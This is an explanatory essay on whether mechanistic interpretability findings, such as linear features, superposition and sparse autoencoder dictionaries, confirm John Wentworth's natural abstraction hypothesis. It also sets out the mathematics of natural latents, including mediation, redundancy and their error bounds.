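# Did the discovery of linear features in neural networks confirm natural abstraction theory?

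## What are natural abstractions and linear features?

Natural abstraction theory is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. John Wentworth has been the theory's main developer since about 2020. Its central idea is that concepts such as "tree", "pressure" or "water bottle" come from the structure of the physical world and not only from human habits, so other minds, including artificial ones, should arrive at roughly the same concepts.

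The idea of linear features comes from a different field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers there have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a network computes. Wentworth's theory starts from physics and information rather than neural networks, so these findings may support it less than they seem to.

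### Abstraction as what matters far away

The molecules of a gas in a sealed box can be pictured as tiny billiard balls that collide without losing energy. Suppose someone measures every ball very precisely to predict where they will all be later. If the measured angle of one ball's path is off by a small amount Δθ and the ball travels a distance L, the predicted point of impact on the next ball is off by about LΔθ. The second ball's predicted angle is then off by about (L/2R)Δθ, where R is the radius of a ball. Every further collision multiplies the error by about L/2R again. If the gaps are ten times the width of a ball, an error of a billionth of a degree grows to a full degree in nine collisions, and the prediction is soon no better than a guess.

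The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are exceptions. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball but change none of these three quantities, so a rough measurement of the energy today is still a good guide to the energy next week. Anyone who wants to predict the gas far into the future can therefore keep these three numbers and discard the rest, which for a mole of gas means some 10²⁴ positions and velocities.

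Wentworth generalises from cases like this one, describing an abstraction of a system as a small summary that contains all the information about the system that stays relevant far away, after noise in between has wiped out the rest. "Far away" can mean later in time, as with the gas, or elsewhere in space. For example, the jostling of molecules in a resistor makes no difference to a distant part of the circuit, which responds only to the relation between the resistor's voltage and current. AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* uses the example of a water bottle. Six numbers give its position and orientation, and the lid adds a few more, although the bottle contains roughly a mole of particles. The summary depends on which distant place one has in mind. If a house beams a television programme in one direction, the programme is relevant only along the beam.

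Different minds have good reason to settle on the same summary of a gas. The essay *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* points out that even a superintelligence has instruments of limited precision, so it would have to track the same conserved quantities as a human physicist and would be equally ignorant about everything else. The essay then extends the argument beyond physics. Suppose an observer knows a randomly chosen function that turns a million bits into a single yes or no, and knows all but 50 of the bits. The answer is still practically a coin flip. Almost all functions behave this way, so quantities that remain predictable under slight ignorance are rare, and observers who need to predict things have few to choose from. A gas is an unusually clean case, though, and extending this reasoning to trees requires a further argument.

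### The hypothesis in three parts

In 2021 Wentworth stated the natural abstraction hypothesis as three sub-claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

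Wentworth proposed a kind of experiment for each of the three claims. To test abstractability, one would run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, one would check whether a person would recognise the summaries. To test convergence, one would train systems in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions in what the systems have learned. Wentworth considered convergence the more mathematical claim and thought it should eventually rest on theorems about which minds learn which abstractions.

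One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Human-compatibility is easier to believe of "tree" than of "justice", a concept that plausibly owes much to human instincts and history. Convergence could also hold among machines but not extend to people. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, allow that minds may converge on similar abstractions that humans cannot interpret. The hypothesis also does not depend on any one piece of mathematics. The critical review *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from particular formal accounts of what an abstraction is. Wentworth's later formal account, the natural latent, also goes beyond that claim.

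Wentworth expects convergence partly because of how babies learn words. For an image of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples. No child could find the right one by elimination, yet a baby picks up "apple" from one or two examples. Something must already have narrowed the options to a few natural candidates. This is a good argument for some kind of strong prior, but it doesn't show whether the prior comes from the structure of the world or from the human brain.

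Wentworth told AXRP that if the hypothesis holds, someone with the mathematics to recognise natural abstractions would expect to find representations of them inside a neural network.

### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, a list of several thousand activations marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

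A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. No one has defined the term exactly, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a satisfying definition among the field's most significant open questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the word to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses it more narrowly, for roughly any property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. Under the broader definition, a feature can be whatever a researcher chose to look for, which is a reason to be careful about treating a list of features as a list of categories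 that exist in the world independently of researchers.

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and some networks partly work like that. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so researchers look at directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or a vector in the space of activations.

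A toy case with two neurons shows how this works. Let the direction (0.6, 0.8) stand for "this text is in French" and the direction (0.8, −0.6) for "this text is about law". For a French legal text, the network might hold the first concept at strength 3 and the second at strength 2. Its activations are then the weighted sum

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.4, 1.2).

Neither neuron is very meaningful by itself. We can recover "French" by taking the dot product of the activations with the French direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 3. The law direction gives 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 2. Both answers are exactly right because the directions are perpendicular, so neither concept affects the reading of the other.

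The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks represent features as directions, and that when several features are present, the activations are the sum of their vectors, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Deciding whether a text is in French takes substantial computation, and only the last step, which turns the features' strengths into activations, is a simple sum.

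Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong claim, that they represent all concepts linearly, and report counterexamples to the strong one. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that high-level concepts often behave like approximately linear directions, but that real networks seldom reach the perfect arrangement that simple theories predict.

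### More features than dimensions

Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. Suppose the network also has to represent a third concept, "this text is computer code", and gives it the direction (−1, 0). When a text is only code, at strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0), and the dot products are 1 for code, −0.6 for French and −0.8 for law. If the network then sets negative numbers to zero, as a common component called a ReLU does, the false readings for French and law become zero, leaving only code. The readings are also correct for French alone and law alone.

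When French and code appear together, each at strength 1, the activations are (−0.4, 0.8), and the reading for each concept is 0.4 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and the scheme is useful only if the concepts rarely appear together.

Researchers call such storage superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. Large networks have far more room than two neurons. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, and these interfere only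 a little. Olah and colleagues had already described something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same place.

Superposition makes a network hard to read, since no neuron has a label and there are more directions to find than neurons. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild the first network's activations from a few dictionary entries at a time. Training penalises it both for errors in the rebuilt activations and for using too many entries too strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from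 Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million entries. On average fewer than 300 were active for any one token, a word or piece of a word. One entry is active most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. (Many researchers call a dictionary entry a "latent", which has nothing to do with Wentworth's natural latents.)

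Feature universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same or closely matching features. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but called their evidence anecdotal. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong form, in which the same core features arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data, from a weak form, in which networks reach analogous solutions but the particular features vary. They mention natural abstractions as one possible cause of universality and biases built into neural networks as another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still presents linear representation, superposition and universality as hypotheses.

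### What is stored, in what form, and where else

The claim that researchers "found a concept" in a network can mean that the network stores certain information, that it stores the information in a certain form (its encoding), or that other networks store it too. The natural abstraction hypothesis of 2021 is about which information minds pick out and whether different minds pick out the same information. The linear representation hypothesis is about encoding information as directions, which the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't cover.

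A network can hold information about the gas without having a linear feature for it. Imagine a network that predicts the gas and represents the speed of each ball along a separate direction. It has enough information to work out the total energy, but energy depends on the squares of the speeds, so no dot product can read it off. Another network with the same information might compute the energy and represent it along its own direction, which would give it a linear feature for energy. Wentworth described a more extreme case on AXRP, in which a system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally with what looks like pure noise in the middle. Wentworth concluded that good performance alone does not force a readable structure on a system, and that the structure has to come from something else, such as a preference for solutions that survive small changes.

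"Linear" has more than one meaning. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout recovers the features. The network with three concepts and two neurons has linear representation but not full linear accessibility. No single dot product gives the right strength for "code" whichever of the three concepts is active, so the ReLU has to correct the result. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) make the same distinction with the terms linear and non-linear superposition.

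A network may not use all the information it stores. Researchers often test for a concept by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the network's activations. Bereska and Gavves caution that a successful probe shows what information the activations contain, but not whether or how the network uses it.

Comparing features across networks is difficult because the same feature can have different vectors in different networks. Elhage and colleagues note that one can scramble a set of word embeddings with a reversible linear transformation and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow. The network then behaves identically, although the numbers for every direction have changed. Researchers therefore often compare when features are active instead of comparing their raw coordinates. Olah and colleagues warn that this can also mislead, because a detector for fur texture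 in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another would respond to many of the same photographs despite being different features.

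## Who says interpretability confirmed the theory, and how does the argument run?

Hardly anyone has said outright that interpretability confirmed natural abstraction theory. Instead, people cite particular findings as evidence for it, usually in a sentence or two and often with a caveat. Wentworth has made both the broadest claim of this kind and some of the most dismissive remarks.

### "Ample empirical evidence"

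The broadest statement comes at the start of a mathematical paper from September 2025. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin by listing three sorts of convergence:

- *Between people*: language works at all, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples.
- *Between people and AI*: neural networks seem to contain a great deal of structure that people can interpret, including apparent representations of human concepts. The citation is to a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.
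- *Between AI systems*: engineers can graft and merge networks successfully, and Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that different networks represent things in increasingly similar ways.

Together, they write, these amount to "ample empirical evidence" of convergence, which seems to be the default outcome to a large extent.

They don't go on to test this. They next say that no mathematics yet guarantees the convergence we see, and their theorems give conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Their examples are a container of gas, a biased coin, a biased die and a random process with fast and slow parts, and none is a neural network. They offer an intuitive argument for why many kinds of mind would converge, but say that the question "wasn't the main focus". So the paper treats convergence as a known fact that needs a theory, and doesn't report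 that the theory passed a test.

The three observations also differ in strength. People share a brain design, so their success in talking to each other is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. The source for merging is a blog post about combining fine-tuned language models. If two such models started from the same base model, they inherited most of their internal structure from it, so we would expect them to be compatible. The comparisons between separately trained networks are better evidence.

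### What forum readers made of the findings

Readers on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth publishes much of this work, have greeted several papers as support for the hypothesis. An August 2024 post, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, probably has the strongest wording, calling a paper by Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner "among the strongest evidence yet". Chen and Bonner compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with varied designs and training tasks. They found that the networks share a set of dimensions, and that these are also the ones that best match human brain scans. Keeping fewer than ten of them per network hardly reduced its similarity to the brain. The result is appealing because it bears on both convergence and human-compatibility, but the post calls itself a "quick take" and gives almost no argument beyond the paper's abstract.

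Another post, *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, discusses a chess program that learned without human data. Researchers trained linear probes on AlphaZero's hidden layers and could predict many of the quantities that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, uses to judge a position. When they fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's own evaluations, they recovered roughly the values human players give the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 each for a bishop and a knight, and 1 for a pawn). The post says only that the work has "interesting implications" for the hypothesis.

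One commentator did argue directly from linear features, saying that the hypothesis holds for current language models because they represent concepts as vectors. But the commentator explained this by saying that the models absorb human concepts from human text, and allowed that the hypothesis might fail in general. This concedes most of what is at issue, because a model that copies its concepts from people gives little evidence about whether it would have learned them from the world anyway.

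Another reader shared a report that nearly sixty scientific models represent small molecules in similar ways. This reader called it useful evidence but admitted that they hadn't followed the research and didn't know how much it mattered.

### "Probably irrelevant"

In 2025 a forum user asked Wentworth whether one of these papers, by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, was evidence for the hypothesis. It described a way to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matched examples. Wentworth replied that it was evidence in the technical sense, because it makes the hypothesis more probable, but that the right way to think about such a result is that "it's probably irrelevant". By default, Wentworth assumes that empirical machine-learning papers don't measure what their authors think they measure. For instance, a translation method might exploit how often words occur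 in a text as well as what the text means.

Some invented numbers show how a result can be evidence and still hardly matter. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives a probability of about 10–20% to the view that natural abstraction basically fails, so suppose the hypothesis starts at 85%. Suppose also that the paper's result had a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

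(0.85 × 0.9) / (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86.

The probability of the hypothesis rises by about one percentage point. To raise it much more, a result would have to be unlikely if the hypothesis were false, and most convergence papers were not designed to produce such results.

John Wentworth is no more impressed by interpretability in general. *The Plan* (Wentworth 2025), an annual statement of research strategy, describes two routes to understanding abstraction. One is to start from physical systems and work out which summaries suit them, as with the energy of a gas. The other is to start from trained networks, look for laws governing how patterns in the data end up inside a network, and use those laws to learn about the world. Wentworth says most of what people call interpretability is "not particularly relevant" even to the second route, although progress on that route would probably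 count as interpretability. Researchers would have to do more than name the concepts in one network. They would have to work out what several networks represent, and how, then compare the results across designs and datasets.

The earlier *The Plan* (2023) is blunter about linear features. It lists directions in activation space, single neurons, and low-rank components of weight matrices (roughly, simple patterns in a large table of weights) among the "natural units" that researchers have picked because they are easy to measure. Some choices are probably better than others, but in each case researchers chose the unit and then treated it as the network's own. On this account, a neuron or direction that responds to several unrelated things is a sign that they chose the wrong unit.

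These remarks seem hard to reconcile with the "ample empirical evidence" in the September paper. Wentworth's confidence probably never depended on any single network experiment. When the critical review *Natural Abstractions* criticized the lack of major experiments, Wentworth replied that there was a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to other people. He added that the details were still unsettled.

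### Three things the findings could confirm

"Interpretability confirmed the theory" could mean that many kinds of mind do converge on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is. It could also mean that the mathematics of natural latents correctly describes those concepts, or that Wentworth was right to work on abstraction first.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. *An Ontology of Representations*, a February 2026 essay, accepts the mathematical results as genuine contributions but disputes that reality is arranged so that the important concepts have the property those results describe. Minds might also converge for reasons the mathematics doesn't cover. None of the advocates has set out a full argument, but a good one for each claim would go roughly as follows.

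### The case for the phenomenon

1. Networks contain internal structure that matches human concepts.
2. Separately trained networks share much of this structure.
3. The likeness comes from the world, and not from data, designs or training pressures that the learners have in common.
4. The concepts compared so far are a fair sample of the concepts that matter.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the world leads many kinds of mind to roughly the same concepts.

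One objection to premise 1 is that the matching structure may be in language rather than in the things language describes. The post *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that sparse autoencoders find abstract features of words and text, which is "not the same as finding features that correspond to reality". For example, a model can learn a gender feature because it helps predict words. The objection can't fully explain the features, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to photographs. But it does mean that a recognisable label is weak evidence of what a feature tracks.

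*An Ontology of Representations* disputes premise 2 by pointing to a selection effect. Researchers notice and report the features that look alike across networks, and say less about neurons that respond to odd mixtures of things. The shared features with the strongest evidence are also low-level ones like edge detectors, which different networks learn because they are close to the optimal way of encoding small patches of an image. The essay finds much weaker evidence for shared detectors of dogs or trees. Chen and Bonner's result gives premise 2 a little support, because some of the dimensions shared by later layers seem to represent high-level properties of the scene.

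The most serious objections are to premise 3. The first is that most of the image networks in this literature were trained on photographs that people took of objects people care about. A defender can answer that convergence should appear once a model has learned from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. *An Ontology of Representations* replies that people also designed those instruments and chose where to point them, so the combined data is broader but still selected by people. AlphaZero is a better answer, since it had no human games to copy. But chess is a tiny world, and AlphaZero had the same goal as human players. The probes also tested for quantities from Stockfish, a program that people wrote, so they could have missed any concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

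The other objection to premise 3 applies even if the learners share no data. The May 2026 essay *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike partly because both need to swim fast and partly because both inherited a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look nothing like sharks or dolphins. Similarly, learners under similar pressures, such as the need to compress data, may reach similar concepts that would change under a different design or training method. The essay claims that most of the evidence people cite for natural abstraction fits this weaker hypothesis equally well.

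Its main example is a study of image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about which pictures show apples, but adding a pattern that people barely notice can make it confidently report a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, when a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would report a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. So the match with human concepts depended on a design choice, even though the data were still ordinary images.

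A commenter on the essay objected that convergent wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of one phenomenon. This is partly right, because wings would not keep evolving if the physics of air didn't make them useful. But the shapes of sharks and squid both work in water, and physics doesn't determine which one a lineage will evolve. Finding the same concept in two similar networks therefore can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. To do that, researchers would have to vary the design, the objective and the training pressure, and see which concepts still appear.

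Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, disagrees with premise 4. Wentworth had described him as basically rejecting natural abstraction. In a reply to Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours when they are tied to action and, above all, when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is one example, since an AI might have nothing corresponding to human effort. Yudkowsky also counts human values as reflective. Both sides therefore expect networks to have directions for things like a bridge or French text. Another commenter countered that an AI that predicts people well would need some explicit representation of what they value, because their behaviour depends on it. That is plausible, and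 it suggests that looking for representations of human values would be more useful than cataloguing more physical objects.

### The case for the mathematics

1. The world contains natural latents for many of the concepts that minds need.
2. Systems that have to predict well with limited capacity tend to represent those natural latents.
3. The features that researchers have found in networks are natural latents, at least approximately.

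If so, the findings show that the mathematics describes real networks, and the theory deserves credit for more than noticing that concepts converge.

The theorems do not establish premise 1. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent does not always exist for a given set of observations, even approximately. *An Ontology of Representations* raises a further difficulty for their hope that scientific concepts will carry over from old theories to new ones. Newtonian mass is the same for every observer and adds up when objects combine. No single quantity in relativity has exactly both properties, although the two theories agree numerically over a wide range of cases. The essay argues that this partial overlap is weaker than the identity a single stable natural latent would imply. The example doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's results, which allow for approximation, but someone would have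 to show that the approximation is good enough.

Premise 2 rests on intuition. Wentworth and Lorell reason that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with a narrow channel between input and prediction should tend to use it. They also expect a system to track the natural latent if the system has to work without depending on any single input. *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* accepts that natural latents identify one important source of convergence, but says they do not determine which concepts a particular learner will use.

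The argument is weakest at premise 3. Finding a direction that responds to a concept does not show that the concept meets the conditions for a natural latent, which concern probabilities over parts of the world. The mathematics also does not predict an encoding, which Wentworth's 2025 plan lists as an open problem. So the discovery that many features are linear can't by itself confirm the mathematics.

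### The case for the research priority

1. To align a powerful AI, people will need to find its internal concepts and translate them reliably into human ones.
2. Networks contain concepts close enough to human ones for this to work.
3. Nobody can identify the right units inside a network without a better understanding of abstraction.
4. Theoretical work will produce that understanding sooner than further experiments alone.

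The first premise comes from Wentworth's preferred plan, in which researchers look through an AI's concepts for a good goal and then redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. Wentworth calls abstraction a "robust bottleneck", a problem that blocks many different plans and so is worth solving whichever plan people adopt. Interpretability gives the second premise some support, because a programme of translating networks' concepts would look much less promising if networks had turned out to be inscrutable at every level.

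Yudkowsky's doubts about reflective concepts also count against premise 2, because the goals people most want to give an AI involve human values. One reader who accepts natural abstraction objected to the 2025 plan for the same reason, arguing that "love" and "humour" may be natural only for minds built like ours.

For premise 3, *The Plan* (2023) points to a method for editing facts in language models. Researchers look for low-rank components of the weights or activations that seem to correspond to a concept, then adjust them. Wentworth says that such edits are not very robust and that the components turn out to mix several meanings, as one would expect if the units were wrong. One counterexample is the sparse autoencoder, which has since extracted millions of features from a commercial model without any theory of natural latents. These features are directions, and if directions are the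 right units, researchers found them without the theory that was supposed to be the bottleneck. Wentworth can reply that directions are still units that someone chose, but if they are the wrong ones, catalogues of linear features are shakier evidence that networks and people share concepts.

*Natural Abstractions* disputes premise 4. It observed in 2023 that interpretability experiments were already making progress on whether networks share features, while the theory seemed little closer to a major empirical test than two years before. Wentworth replied that the experiments had worked mainly on small, simple pieces of networks and quickly failed on larger ones. The 2025 plan argues more generally that engineering by trial and error tends to work well only where people already have a sound theory to narrow the search. That may be true of engineering, but the success of interpretability experiments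 is poor evidence for it.

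## What does the theory require of a concept inside a network?

Features in networks support the mathematics of abstraction only if they are natural latents, at least approximately. A natural latent has an exact definition, so someone could check each feature against it. The definition concerns what information a variable carries and puts almost no constraint on how a network stores that information.

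### Mediation and redundancy

A variable is a natural latent only relative to chosen observables, which are parts of the world that an agent could look at. These observables, X₁ and X₂, might be two patches of a photograph, two halves of a document or two separate regions of a gas.

The first condition is mediation. A variable M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent for anyone who knows M:

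P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M).

Suppose a die has an unknown bias, and let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the next 500. X₁ helps predict X₂ only because it reveals the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the bias mediates between X₁ and X₂.

The second condition is redundancy. A variable R is redundant if each observable determines it on its own, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour, which one can read off any small patch of the bike in a picture.

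Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ is a mediator, because someone who already knows all of X₁ can learn nothing more from it, and a constant is redundant, because its value is known without looking at any data. A natural latent has to meet both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium does, because it can be measured in any region, and once the temperature is known, measuring one region gives no further information about others that are not too close to it.

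Even the gas qualifies only approximately, because a finite region gives a slightly noisy reading. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent, which is rare. We therefore need a way to measure how far a variable is from being an exact natural latent.

The usual measure is entropy, written H, which is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.469 bits. H(R | X₁) is the average uncertainty about R that remains for someone who has seen X₁. A related quantity, the mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M), is the number of bits that X₁ reveals about X₂ to someone who already knows M. The two errors are then:

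- *Mediation error*, ε_med: the value of I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is zero if M mediates exactly.
- *Redundancy error*, ε_red: the larger of H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), which is zero if R is exactly redundant.

The definition sets no threshold for either error, so "approximately natural" is a matter of degree. A continuous quantity, such as a die's bias, needs rounding before its redundancy error is meaningful, because no finite number of rolls determines every digit of the bias.

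### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. Intuitively, M is the only channel between the two observables and both contain R, so R must have passed through M.

Here is the proof for two observables. For a fixed value of M, let p be the probability that R equals a particular value r. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal R, each equals r with probability p, and so do both together. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the probability that both functions equal r is also p × p. Therefore p = p², which means p is 0 or 1, so anyone who knows M knows R for certain.

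The approximate version is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The terms come from splitting the uncertainty that M leaves about R into the part that knowing X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines R. The other part is the information X₁ gives about R beyond M. Because X₂ also nearly determines R, this exceeds the information X₁ gives about X₂ beyond M by at most another ε_red, and mediation limits that information about X₂ to ε_med.

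Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch usually has the same winner as the first, except when the coin is close to fair. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about which side won the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the first winner by at most about 0.12 bits. (The first batch fixes its own winner exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and a more careful count gives 0.058.)

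The winning side is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent, because the two batches remain strongly dependent even when it is known. If the first batch contained 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and knowing only that heads won isn't enough to predict that.

### What one agent can guarantee about another

The theorem matters for alignment because the mediator and the redundant variable can belong to different minds. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different internal variables. Bob's variable mediates between the observables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it. Alice can be sure of this without looking inside Bob's model. (The comparison makes sense because Alice's variable can be worked out from the observables, which appear in both models.)

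Conversely, natural latents are the only mediating variables that come with such a guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including X₁, so Alice's guarantee holds only if X₁ determines her variable. The same is true of X₂, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Alice's variable may not determine Bob's, since Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent over the same observables, each determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

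*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a network that has learned to predict rolls of a biased die. If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, those activations must contain the bias and may contain other information too. If the researcher instead finds activations that can be determined from either batch alone, the bias must contain all the information they carry, which might be only the rate of ones and twos. Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information as the bias.

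One can get a more general result about networks almost for free. Take a simple network that reads X₁, processes it layer by layer and predicts X₂. Its prediction can depend on X₁ only through the activations of each layer in turn, so in the network's own model of the data, every complete layer is a mediator. If the predictions are also perfect, the theorem applies, and every layer must contain every natural latent over X₁ and X₂. (Language models are messier. Later words can draw on activations at many earlier positions and layers, so the mediator is that whole collection.)

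This constrains what a network contains, but a layer that only copied X₁ would also satisfy it. A network could memorise the first 500 rolls, have no feature for the bias, and still "contain" the bias in the theorem's sense. For the network to form the concept, there must also be some pressure to discard information other than the bias.

A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* describes an informal experiment that shows how much this pressure can matter. The commenter trained the same architecture, with the same kind of training signal, on bodies of text of different sizes. A network that could memorise its text reached 97% training accuracy, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. A network whose text was too large to memorise reached only 42.75%, but it could sort passages from unseen novels into coherent concepts. The experiment suggests that accurate prediction is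 not enough to make a network form reusable concepts, though it did not measure mediation or redundancy.

### What the agents must already share

The guarantee depends on three assumptions about Alice and Bob:

- They assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- They divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Bob's variable explains all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

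The first is less demanding than it sounds, in that Alice and Bob may have learned from different sources and may disagree about everything except the chosen observables. However, they must agree exactly on those observables, which is very demanding. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell concede in a forum exchange about the paper that they have no such allowance for approximate agreement. Two language models never assign exactly the same probabilities to text, so the theorem as stated doesn't strictly cover any real pair of them. Wentworth and Lorell have partial ways around this, including a version of natural latents based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program.

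The second assumption drew one of the main objections in the 2023 critical review. Suppose two particles are always either both near +1 or both near −1. If the observables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the pair is on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass shows which side the pair is on, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles have not changed.

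Wentworth replied that physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, because influences travel locally. Variables that blend the states of five widely separated patches of space make little sense. One reviewer was not fully persuaded, since a centre of mass blends many particles and is still a reasonable quantity.

Locality seems a good answer for gases and photographs, but it helps less in deciding how finely to divide things. A single roll of a die reveals almost nothing about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant over 1,000 separate rolls, but it is nearly redundant over two batches of 500. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables this way, partly because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. This makes mathematical sense, but whether a concept qualifies can then depend on how the person testing it chooses to group the observables.

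A reader of the review raised a puzzle about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water lie on the floor. You can't tell from any one of them that there are three objects, so "three" is not redundant over the objects. It is redundant over other observables, such as two photographs of the whole floor. Anyone who claims that "three" is a natural abstraction must then explain why photographs, rather than objects, are the right observables.

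Redundancy may be harder to establish for things that people value. In the exchange with Wentworth and Lorell, another reader pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not come close to determining. Such things fail redundancy over those readings, even if both agents predict the readings equally well.

### No preferred encoding

The mediation and redundancy conditions don't constrain how a network stores a natural latent. If each value of the latent gets its own new label, the relabelled variable meets both conditions exactly as well as the original. The new label determines the old value, so mediation still holds. Each observable determines the old value, and therefore the new label, so redundancy holds too.

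Suppose the season is a natural latent over photographs from two parts of a park. A network could give each season its own direction, place spring, summer, autumn and winter at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a single direction, or place them at the corners of a square. These encodings are one-to-one relabellings of each other, but they differ in what a linear probe can detect. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations and checks whether it passes a threshold. If each season has its own direction, a probe can pick out any season. If the seasons lie along a single direction, it can pick out spring or winter but not summer, which lies between spring and autumn. If they are at the corners of a square, it can pick out any one season but can't separate two opposite corners from the other two.

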